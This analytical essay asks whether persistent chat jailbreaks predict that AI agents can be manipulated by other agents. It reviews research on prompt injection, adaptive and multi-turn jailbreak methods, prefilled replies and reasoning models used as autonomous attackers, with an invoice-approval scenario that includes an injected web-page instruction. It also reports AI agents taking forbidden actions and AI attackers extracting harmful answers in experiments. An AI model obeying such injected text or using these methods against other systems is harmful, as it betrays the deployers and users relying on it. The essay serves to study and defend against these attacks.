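# Do persistent chat jailbreaks predict that AI agents can be manipulated by other agents?

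## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and three kinds of prediction

A jailbreak is a user input that gets an AI language model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as writing a phishing email when the user frames the request as a scene in a novel. Developers have trained chat models against jailbreaks for years, but people have kept finding new ones that work on each new generation of models, a pattern called jailbreak persistence. The same kinds of models are now also used as agents that read email, run code, spend money and exchange messages with other people's AI systems. How well the long record of chat jailbreaks predicts attacks between AI agents, which have a much shorter record, depends on what one hopes to predict and on some distinctions that people often blur when they talk about jailbreaks.

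### From chat model to agent

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it will continue a request for a phishing email as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it further on conversations in which the assistant behaves as they want, which includes declining certain requests. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some answers and penalises others. For a long time, developers usually trained models to refuse such requests outright. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on gentler alternatives, cites research that found this kind of safety shallow and brittle. OpenAI's newer method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), scores the answer rather than the request. The penalty grows with the severity of the harmful information the model reveals, and a helpful but harmless partial answer earns a reward.

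Training makes a forbidden answer less likely but may not remove the model's ability to produce it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. An automated grader that looked for specific and convincing content found no failures when the model answered each request once, but found at least one failure for half of the requests when the model answered each a hundred times.

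An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, which are ordinary software such as a calendar or an expense system. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds two parts that a simple chatbot lacks: a memory that can last across sessions and, where several agents share the work, a channel for messages between them. Memory matters for security because text stored in it can affect what the agent does days later. A lingering jailbreak is one that stays in a model's context and may affect its later actions.

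Suppose a small company uses an AI purchasing agent. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the company places before every conversation, tells it to compare invoices with orders and delivery notes and pay those that match. It receives an invoice for forty office chairs that nobody ordered or delivered, and it encounters three attempts to get the invoice approved. The office manager, who is the agent's user, asks it to approve the invoice and, when it refuses, says this is an audit drill. The supplier's web page, which the agent opens to check a bank detail, contains a line telling AI systems to treat all open invoices as approved. The supplier's sales agent, another AI system, writes that the chairs arrived on Tuesday and asks for payment.

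All of this reaches the model as text in one context. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. When the agent uses a tool, the software adds the tool's reply to the list and runs the model again. There is no role for somebody else's agent, so messages from the supplier's agent have to be given one of the existing roles, most naturally tool or user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model processes the whole list as a single stream of tokens, with tags marking where each role starts and stops.

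The tags carry rank. In OpenAI's scheme the company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injected text, compared several vendors' documents and put messages from sub-agents on the bottom tier, beside web pages. But the model has to learn to respect this ranking, and the ranking can fail. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's next action as a sample from the model *f*:

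*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the actions and observations so far, and *M*ₜ is memory. Whether the action is legitimate also depends on which sources the system has authenticated and what each may access. The right-hand side of the formula omits those facts, so the model has to infer them from the text, some of which an attacker may have written.

### Who attacks, and whose rules break

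Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Prompt injection happens when an outsider places instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. The three requests about the chairs show how the two differ.

| Who wants approval | Where the text arrives | Whose rules the approval breaks | What to call it if it works |
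|---|---|---|---|
| The office manager, with the audit story | User turn | The model developer's rule against helping with fraud | Jailbreak |
| The supplier's web page | Tool output | The company's instructions to its agent | Prompt injection |
| The supplier's agent | Message from a peer, under a tool or user label | The company's instructions to its agent | Prompt injection if the agent follows an order; deception if it accepts a false statement |

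The manager is entitled to give the agent orders but gives one it shouldn't follow, while the web page isn't entitled to give it orders at all. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes jailbreaks, where the source has authority but the objective is off limits, from injections through outside content, where the source has no authority. Safety training can't protect the purchasing agent with a general rule such as "refuse to approve invoices", because approving invoices is its daily work. Siu and colleagues stress that the same action can be proper or a breach depending on who asked for it and why.

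Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. If a web page gets a coding agent to write malware, an outsider's text has made the agent break its developer's safety rules. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed jailbreaks of agents, count such a case as both. They classify how an attack enters separately from what the attacker wants. Many security researchers also speak of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the instructions of the company that deployed the model. Still, Damianakis and Psounis are right that neither category contains the other. If an attacker gets a customer-service bot to recommend a competitor, the bot has broken no safety rule. A user who wraps a forbidden request in role-play and sends it to a model with no system prompt isn't overriding anyone's instructions.

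A peer agent is another AI agent whose messages the target receives as part of its work. Peer agents differ in how much authority they have over the target. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, treats a copy of Claude that assigns work to other copies as their operator or user, so they should give weight to its instructions. The results they send back count only as information. An agent that negotiates for somebody else has no authority over Claude. The supplier's agent is in the same position, but it is harder to disregard than a web page because the purchasing agent needs it for information about prices and delivery dates. A rule against following its instructions doesn't protect the purchasing agent from false statements it may make.

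### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of tries in which an attack works. The difficulty is what counts as a try. Some studies count single attempts. Others allow many attempts at one goal and score the goal as lost if any of them works, which makes the rate a share of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published comparisons that mixed the two. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then

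P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, the same attack has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first method's rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second's on a single answer. With 392 tries, even the 1% attack would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

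The formula also can't reliably convert a rate per attempt into a rate per contest, because targets are rarely equally hard. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted malicious instructions for five harmful tasks in data that an agent would read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* puts the average success rate at 57% for one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80% because the attacks worked easily for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

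Uneven difficulty across tasks can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model fails on 1% of attempts at every task, and another always fails on 10% of tasks and never on the rest. Per attempt, the first model looks ten times safer (1% against 10%). But if an attacker gets a hundred attempts at each task, the first model fails at least once on 63% of tasks, while the second still fails on 10%. Both rates are correct, but a buyer who expects a persistent attacker should care about the rate over many attempts.

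The same arithmetic applies to headline results from large competitions. CAISI helped to analyse one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and attackers succeeded at least once against every model. With roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a success rate of one in a thousand would have made that outcome nearly certain.

Rewording an attack also gives the attacker extra tries. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three templates for one jailbreak method on a small open model. The best template worked on 69% of requests, but for 88% of requests, at least one of the three worked. The measured success rate also depends on the grader. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a program that looked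 for refusal phrases, but in only 2.7% according to the grader that looked for specific and convincing content. For one of the three models, they read the 50 answers that another scoring program had selected, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

### What jailbreaks might predict

The prediction of existence is that because chat models can be jailbroken, agents can be manipulated by other agents. It is the easiest to support, since one well-documented case establishes that such manipulation is possible. Failed attacks do little to refute it. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at the usual 95% confidence), and at that rate an attacker with another thousand attempts would very probably succeed. The system's design could provide a stronger refutation. For example, if the payment software rejects any invoice without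 a matching order number, the company won't pay such an invoice even if the supplier's agent persuades the purchasing agent to approve it. The causal part of the prediction needs separate support, in the form of some evidence that hostile agents exploit the same weakness as jailbreaks.

The prediction of ranking is more ambitious. It holds that models which resist jailbreaks better also resist manipulation by agents better, so a buyer could use a chat benchmark to choose the safer purchasing agent. Testing this requires both kinds of score for the same models, with equal numbers of attempts, comparable graders, and enough models to see whether the two rankings agree. If the rankings are unrelated, the prediction fails, even if every model can be fooled. The choice of chat score also matters. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes a safety test, which uses plain harmful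 requests, from a jailbreak test, which measures how far a model's behaviour worsens when a tester disguises those requests. Mia and colleagues found that models that did well with plain requests did not necessarily do well with disguised ones, and they score the security of agents separately from both. Even closely matching rankings would need careful interpretation, since newer models might do better on both tests simply because their makers trained them for both.

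People who maintain these systems will care most about the prediction of repair, which holds that a defence that reduces jailbreaks also reduces manipulation by agents. Correlations across models cannot settle this, so one has to add the defence to a model and measure both kinds of attack before and after. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports roughly this kind of experiment. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conflicts between instructions. For example, one message might allow only the answers "Yes" and "No", while a lower-ranking message contained an attempt to get a different answer. After training, the model's score on a test of conflicts between developers and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95. It also refused more forbidden requests when the system prompt spelled out the safety rules, and became better at ignoring hostile instructions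 in tool output. OpenAI argues that requests for forbidden content and injected commands exploit the same root cause, which is that the model follows the wrong instruction. The results are decent evidence that such a defence also helps against injections in web pages. However, a fixed set of injections is easier to withstand than an opponent who adapts, and none of the tests involved a hostile agent. Other defences look much less likely to carry over. A filter that searches for weapon recipes, for example, will block some jailbreaks but let through an instruction such as "Approve the invoice for the chairs."

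### Obedience, false belief and changed aims

OpenAI's explanation fits an agent that obeys the wrong party, as when the purchasing agent follows the instruction on the web page. An agent can also go wrong while trying to follow the company's instructions. If it accepts a false claim that the chairs arrived on Tuesday, it will pay the invoice. A "belief" here need only be information that the agent's actions depend on.

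Real attacks mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles, and told it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI concludes that detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, as a shop caps the refunds its staff may grant.

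The third possibility is that the agent's aims change. Over several weeks the supplier's agent might argue that good relations with suppliers matter more than exact records, until the purchasing agent lets small discrepancies pass for every supplier it deals with. Nobody has ordered it to, and it may have the facts of each invoice right. A test that checks only whether the agent paid for the chairs will record the same failure in all three cases, so a tester has to intervene to distinguish them. Deleting the planted instruction should stop an agent that was merely obeying, and a genuine delivery record should correct one that was misinformed. An agent whose aims have shifted may keep approving bad invoices after both. It lacks value robustness, which is how far a model's aims and moral judgements stay the same under pressure, argument or changed context. A model could be very good at refusing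 forbidden requests and still have poor value robustness.

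## Why chat jailbreaks keep working

How well chat jailbreaks predict the manipulation of agents depends on why the jailbreaks work. An agent reading a stranger's message may be safe from jailbreaks that rely on something only a chat user can do, but a weakness that comes from how developers train models should remain when those models are used as agents. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some seem more likely than others to apply to agents.

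### Competing goals and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, is the best-known early explanation of why jailbreaks work, based on tests of GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can exploit conflicts between the first two goals and the third. For example, a user asks for something forbidden and adds that the reply must begin with a cheerful agreement. Requests about format are normally harmless, so the model strongly tends to follow them. After that opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, so the model becomes more likely to give the forbidden answer.

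Jailbreaks that exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions still work on models newer than those of 2023. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Role-play, which exploits this readiness, was still among the most effective.

The same conflict should arise in agents, though less because they obey other agents. A well-trained purchasing agent will give little weight to instructions from the supplier's agent. But developers also train agents to finish their tasks, and the supplier's agent can present an improper step as part of the task. For example, it might write that next week's paper delivery can't go out until someone pays the invoice for the chairs.

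Wei and colleagues' other explanation is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training. The model may therefore understand a request written in a form that its safety training never included. Their standard example was Base64, which encodes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read a harmful request in Base64 and answer it, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode the request well enough for the attack to work. Greater ability can thus make a model vulnerable to new attacks unless its safety training improves to match.

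Attackers have since tried many other disguises. Mia and colleagues catalogued 116 attacks, including one that draws the sensitive words as pictures made of keyboard characters and another that presents the request as unfinished computer code. Developers can train models to resist a disguise once they know about it, and the best-defended models now resist the older ones well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working.

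Gaps in safety training seem likely to matter at least as much for agents as for chatbots. An agent reads invoices, error logs, database records and messages from other companies' software, and developers can't train on every combination. This is an inference from how safety training works, and developers can narrow the gaps by training on such material. Still, it suggests that a model's good record against disguised chat requests is weak evidence of how it will handle formats that only agents encounter.

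### The first words of a reply

Qi and colleagues proposed a more mechanical explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They compared models before and after safety training and found that the two versions differed most in the first few tokens of a reply (a token is a word or part of a word). When they wrote the opening of a refusal for a model without safety training, it often went on to refuse, and a safety-trained model often complied when they wrote the opening of a compliant answer.

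A little probability explains why this matters. Let *x* be a harmful request, *s* the opening of a compliant reply and *r* the rest of it. The chance that the model writes the whole reply is

P(*s*, *r* | *x*) = P(*s* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *s*)

Safety training can make a compliant reply very unlikely just by reducing the chance that the model starts one. If the model is still nearly as likely to continue after a compliant opening, an attacker who can supply that opening gets the rest almost as easily as before.

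Li and colleagues tested how much the position of such an opening matters. They had an AI model rewrite each harmful request as the first line of someone's reasoning about how to carry it out. In recent safety-trained models, putting this line at the end of the user's message raised the attack success rate (here the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response) by only 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points, while putting it at the start of the model's own reply raised the rate by 34.6 to 41.4 points. In one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the second placement raised the rate from 0.6% to 96.5%.

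This is mostly reassuring for attacks between agents. Some services let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, but another company's agent can normally add text only to the input, where the same words had much less effect. The supplier's agent could still ask the model to begin its reply with particular words, which brings back the conflict between following instructions and refusing. An agent also writes many replies during a task, and a refusal at the end may come too late. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's final answer could look safe even though its planning, memory or tool use had already become unsafe.

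### Attackers who adapt

All these weaknesses matter more because attackers choose their prompts after the developer has chosen a defence. Once the developer releases a model, attackers see what it refuses and change their approach, and a persistent attacker needs only one new attack that works.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as its normal score. It solved 10.0% with the original safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI improved them.

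That zero applies to one attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to each round's findings. AISI found new universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew about before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Similarly, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* attributes most of the remaining successes to attacks that revise themselves after each failure.

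Developers can also train models to resist attackers who adapt, at least to some extent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which attackers change strategy over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests, so it had learned more than a list of known prompts.

Of the proposed causes, adaptation by attackers should carry over to agents most directly, because it doesn't depend on any particular flaw in the model. A supplier's agent that receives a reply to each message can learn which arguments fail and try others, and an AI attacker can do this with little effort. How much it can learn still depends on the system around the target. A purchasing agent that gives no reasons for rejecting an invoice, and hands the case to a person after the second request, offers an attacker much less to learn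 from than a chatbot that keeps replying.

### How long a jailbreak takes now

There is strong evidence that chat jailbreaks keep working. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including requests that the model carried out as an agent over many turns.

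Over the same period, the effort required to jailbreak a system rose sharply in some areas. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a public method, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Such an increase puts the attack beyond many people who would otherwise try it and gives the company more time to notice and ban those who do.

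The progress is uneven, however. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some safeguards cover only one category of request, and companies have put the most work into the most dangerous categories. More capable models aren't reliably safer either. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer has put into them.

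Open models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found large safety gains within the Qwen, GLM and Mistral families during 2025. But three models from the second half of that year, including one from the GLM family, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024.

By mid-2026, developers differed greatly in how well their models resisted jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its automated toolkit. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or hacking.

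| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for hacking alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks unbroken in FAR.AI's test and repeatedly broken in AISI's. The results are compatible because the testing conditions differed. OpenAI gave AISI's experts the exact wording of its policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the filters flagged, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. FAR.AI modelled a low-effort attacker and held back some attacks. Its figures are closer to what a casual criminal would face, while AISI's results give a better idea of the weaknesses that remain to be found.

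Claude Fable 5 shows how quickly findings about a model's jailbreaks can change. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak for hacking. Access returned on 1 July after a fix, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. At the end of July, FAR.AI reported that it had found no universal jailbreak for the model.

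In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell nearly fivefold. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI says it built its fixed jailbreak sets from prompts designed to break earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. But half of the prompts in those sets came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra's high scores on them probably reflect more than familiarity with the attacks.

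Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try several models and use the weakest, so one badly defended model is enough. The supplier's agent has to manipulate whichever model the company uses, so making that model harder to manipulate could protect the company even if its competitors use models with weaker defences. But the largest measured increases in the effort needed to jailbreak models concern biological weapons and hacking, and a false invoice belongs to neither category. A model that takes seven hours to break on biology might still approve the chairs after one plausible message.

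### Jailbreaks that stay in context

An attacker who wants an agent to carry out a long task needs more than one unsafe reply. OpenAI notes that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of turns and would require much more effort if each turn needed a separate jailbreak. A jailbreak that stays in the context could spare the attacker that effort. It is unclear how much it would still affect the model later, especially after someone has reminded the agent to behave safely.

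In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied this with eight small and medium-sized open models acting as agents. They wrote 192 workplace tasks that combined legitimate work with an improper request. In one task, the agent is an airline records clerk. Company policy forbids marking an aircraft defect as deferred without a signed page, but the ticket contains a request to do so for a cargo door before the signature arrives.

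The researchers froze each task at two points, before and after the agent drafted its document, and resumed it from each point under different conditions. In one version, the agent received a neutral reminder to review the remaining work. In another, it was reminded to check for harm and missing permissions, stop any unsafe action and continue the legitimate work. The researchers also ran every task with a jailbreak in the user's message and with harmless text of similar length in its place. For the cargo door task, the jailbreak was a jumble of words and symbols, and the replacement was a passage about a river valley.

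After both reminders, the agent took the forbidden action in anywhere from 1.0% of risky cases (Qwen3.6-27B) to 85.7% (Qwen3-14B). These rates combine runs with and without a jailbreak, so they don't measure how often a jailbreak still works after a safety reminder. Separating the two kinds of runs gives very different results.

| Model | Unsafe after both reminders, jailbreak kept | Unsafe after both reminders, jailbreak replaced |
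|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 13.2% | 1.8% |

Across all eight models, the rate of persistent unsafe action was 19.3% with the jailbreak and 19.9% without it, and in five models it was higher without it. Both versions of the task contained the improper request, which was apparently enough to cause the unsafe action in most of these models. The exceptions are Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B, where the differences are large enough to suggest that the jailbreak text had a lasting effect. However, the figures have no margins of error, and they leave out cases in which the jailbreak changed behaviour after only one of the reminders.

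The experiment is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers scripted the earlier steps, and the agent had not yet taken the forbidden action when they resumed the task. They therefore measured the effect of having jailbreak text in the context, which may differ from the effect of having already given in to a jailbreak. The two starting points partly test whether progress on a task makes it harder for an agent to stop. In all four Qwen models, persistent unsafe action was more common once the agent had drafted its document. In Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 65 of 380 runs to 155 of 380. It was less common after drafting in the other four models, so the effect of progress seems to depend on the model.

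In six of the eight models, fewer runs included the forbidden action after the safety reminder than after the neutral one. The drop was steepest in Qwen3.6-27B, from 68 runs to 10. In the other two models the number rose, from 671 to 701 in Qwen3-14B and from 66 to 93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the Llama runs that were unsafe after the safety reminder had stopped short after the neutral one, without doing anything forbidden. The instruction to continue legitimate work may have led the agent to carry out everything on the ticket.

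Wang and colleagues also report that the safety reminder could disrupt harmless work. Mistral-Small-24B had the highest rate, failing to complete 98 of the 748 harmless runs (13.1%) that it had completed after the neutral reminder. But it also completed 99 that it had failed to complete after the neutral reminder, so it had no net loss. Some of what looks like excessive caution may therefore be sensitivity to a change in wording. Qwen3.5-9B did have a net loss, since it failed to complete 57 runs that it had completed after the neutral reminder and gained only 9.

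Finally, the researchers tried to predict these outcomes from the model's internal state. After giving the model the neutral reminder, they replaced its internal state in one of the last layers with the state produced by the safety reminder, and measured how much its scores for the next token changed. They then used this measurement in a simple statistical model to predict outcomes on tasks that had not been used to fit it. To predict persistent unsafe action, they used the difference between the measurements with and without the jailbreak.

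They judged the predictions by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random run with the outcome gets a higher score than a random run without it)

A coin toss would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1. The highest scores among the seven or eight models for each outcome were 0.675 for runs in which the safety reminder led to safe completion, 0.702 for persistent unsafe action and 0.777 for disrupted harmless work. Only nine of the 23 results had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 0.5, so the predictions behind the other 14 may have been no better than chance.

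Even the best predictor of persistent unsafe action would make a poor alarm. It worked on Gemma-3-12B, where about one run in six with the jailbreak present was unsafe after both reminders. Given one of these unsafe runs and one that wasn't, the predictor would score the unsafe run lower about three times in ten.

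## What changes when the attacker is an AI model

People wrote the best-known chat jailbreaks by hand and shared what worked, whereas a supplier's agent would write and revise its own messages. Researchers already test models with automated attackers, which are AI models that write, test and revise attacks. If these attackers exploit the same weaknesses as people, human jailbreaks are a good guide to what agents will face from each other, but otherwise a model could resist human attackers well and still be manipulated by an AI.

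### The attacker's loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop. The attacker proposes messages, scores the target's replies, selects the most promising attempts and updates its approach before the next round. People do the same thing less formally. In the paper's automated search, one AI model wrote the messages and another rated each result from 1 to 10. The rating matters because an attacker that learns only whether each attempt succeeded can't tell which failures came close.

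Three widely used methods, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, run this loop differently. In PAIR, the attacker rewrites one prompt after each reply, and the target sees only the latest version. In TAP, the attacker writes several variants at a time, drops the weak ones and develops the rest, so its attempts form a tree. Crescendo uses a single conversation that starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. If the target refuses, the attacker revises its last message and tries again. A supplier's agent could use any of these methods. It might submit a new payment query each time, or it might start with friendly messages about delivery times and bring up the chairs in its tenth message.

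Published tests gave the methods different budgets, so it is hard to say which is strongest. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) allowed each method the same number of queries. TAP did best overall, but Crescendo did better than PAIR and TAP on the more robust targets. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that use long conversations and found that their ranking changed with the number of turns and retries and with the judge that scored the replies. When these were held constant, the way an attacker wrote its prompts made the most difference. A hybrid built from parts of Crescendo and parts of another method beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models. A model that withstands every published method may therefore still fail against a new combination of them.

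### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used a much simpler set-up in which four reasoning models, which work through a problem in private before they answer, attacked nine widely used models. Each attacker received one of 70 harmful requests and a list of persuasive techniques, then talked to each target for ten turns without further help. Three AI judges rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

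The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a reply scored 5 from any target, so each request could succeed in any of 360 replies across 36 conversations. The success rate per reply was far lower, ranging by category from 2.31% (drugs) to 7.89% (cybercrime). The figures for individual models are more informative, although each attacker's figure still combines results from nine targets and each target's figure combines results from four attackers.

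| Role | Model | Share of the 70 requests with at least one top score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 12.86% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's lead is too large to be luck. The study's 2025 preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude and 23% to 44.5% for Llama, the next most resistant target. Yet Claude didn't stand out when the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, without an attacker. Its average harm score was 0.457, the third highest of the nine, behind Grok 3 (0.557) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.519). Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.16, so the scores are too close to rank the models. That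 makes it hard to choose a model with such a test. Direct requests barely separated Claude from DeepSeek-V3, but persistent AI attackers got top-scoring answers to 2 requests from Claude and 63 from DeepSeek-V3.

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the attackers' success to their ability to reason. When DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, played the attacker on a sample of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies scored 5. But Qwen3 235B does reason, and it drew a lower average harm score (0.55) than DeepSeek-V3 (0.885). It often announced its tactics to the target, or lost track of its role and argued against the jailbreak. Reasoning probably helps an attacker but clearly isn't enough, and the comparison is weak because it includes only one non-reasoning model.

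The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. They failed when they were only briefly told to jailbreak the target, and they took most of their tactics from the list they had been given. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in about 85% of their messages, an educational or research pretext in 69% and a hypothetical scenario in 66%. People had used all of these on chatbots for years. Past jailbreaks by people were a good guide to these AI-written attacks, partly because people had drawn on them to write the attackers' instructions.

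The researchers greatly reduced harm scores by attaching a reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if earlier messages had been leading towards something harmful. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, 5 of 900 replies received a harm score of 5. The average score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 for the same attacker in the main experiment. The researchers didn't measure how often the reminder made the target refuse harmless requests.

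### Stronger attackers and reluctant ones

Safety training hampered some of the attackers in that study. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. When an attacker refuses to attack, the measured success rate falls even though the target is no safer. A criminal can avoid these refusals by removing the safety training from an open model.

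Panfilov and colleagues did exactly that for research purposes. They trained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples, so that refusals wouldn't distort the results, and then tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. Attackers succeeded more often the better they did on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to jailbreak. For a typical target, the researchers fitted this relationship:

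logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

Here *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, and logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked. If the two models have equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 0.62 would succeed on about 5% of requests against a target that scores 0.85, and on about 80% if the scores were swapped.

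This result looks more dependable for attackers than for targets. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of how their developer had trained them, and the researchers left them out of the fit. AISI also found only a weak link between capability and resistance. The finding about attackers is the worrying one for the purchasing agent, because the company chooses its own model but not its suppliers' models. A supplier's upgrade could make the agent easier to manipulate even if the company changes nothing.

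Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, than with scores on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on an understanding of people. That understanding might also help one agent convince another of a false statement, though these tests measured only whether attacks obtained forbidden answers.

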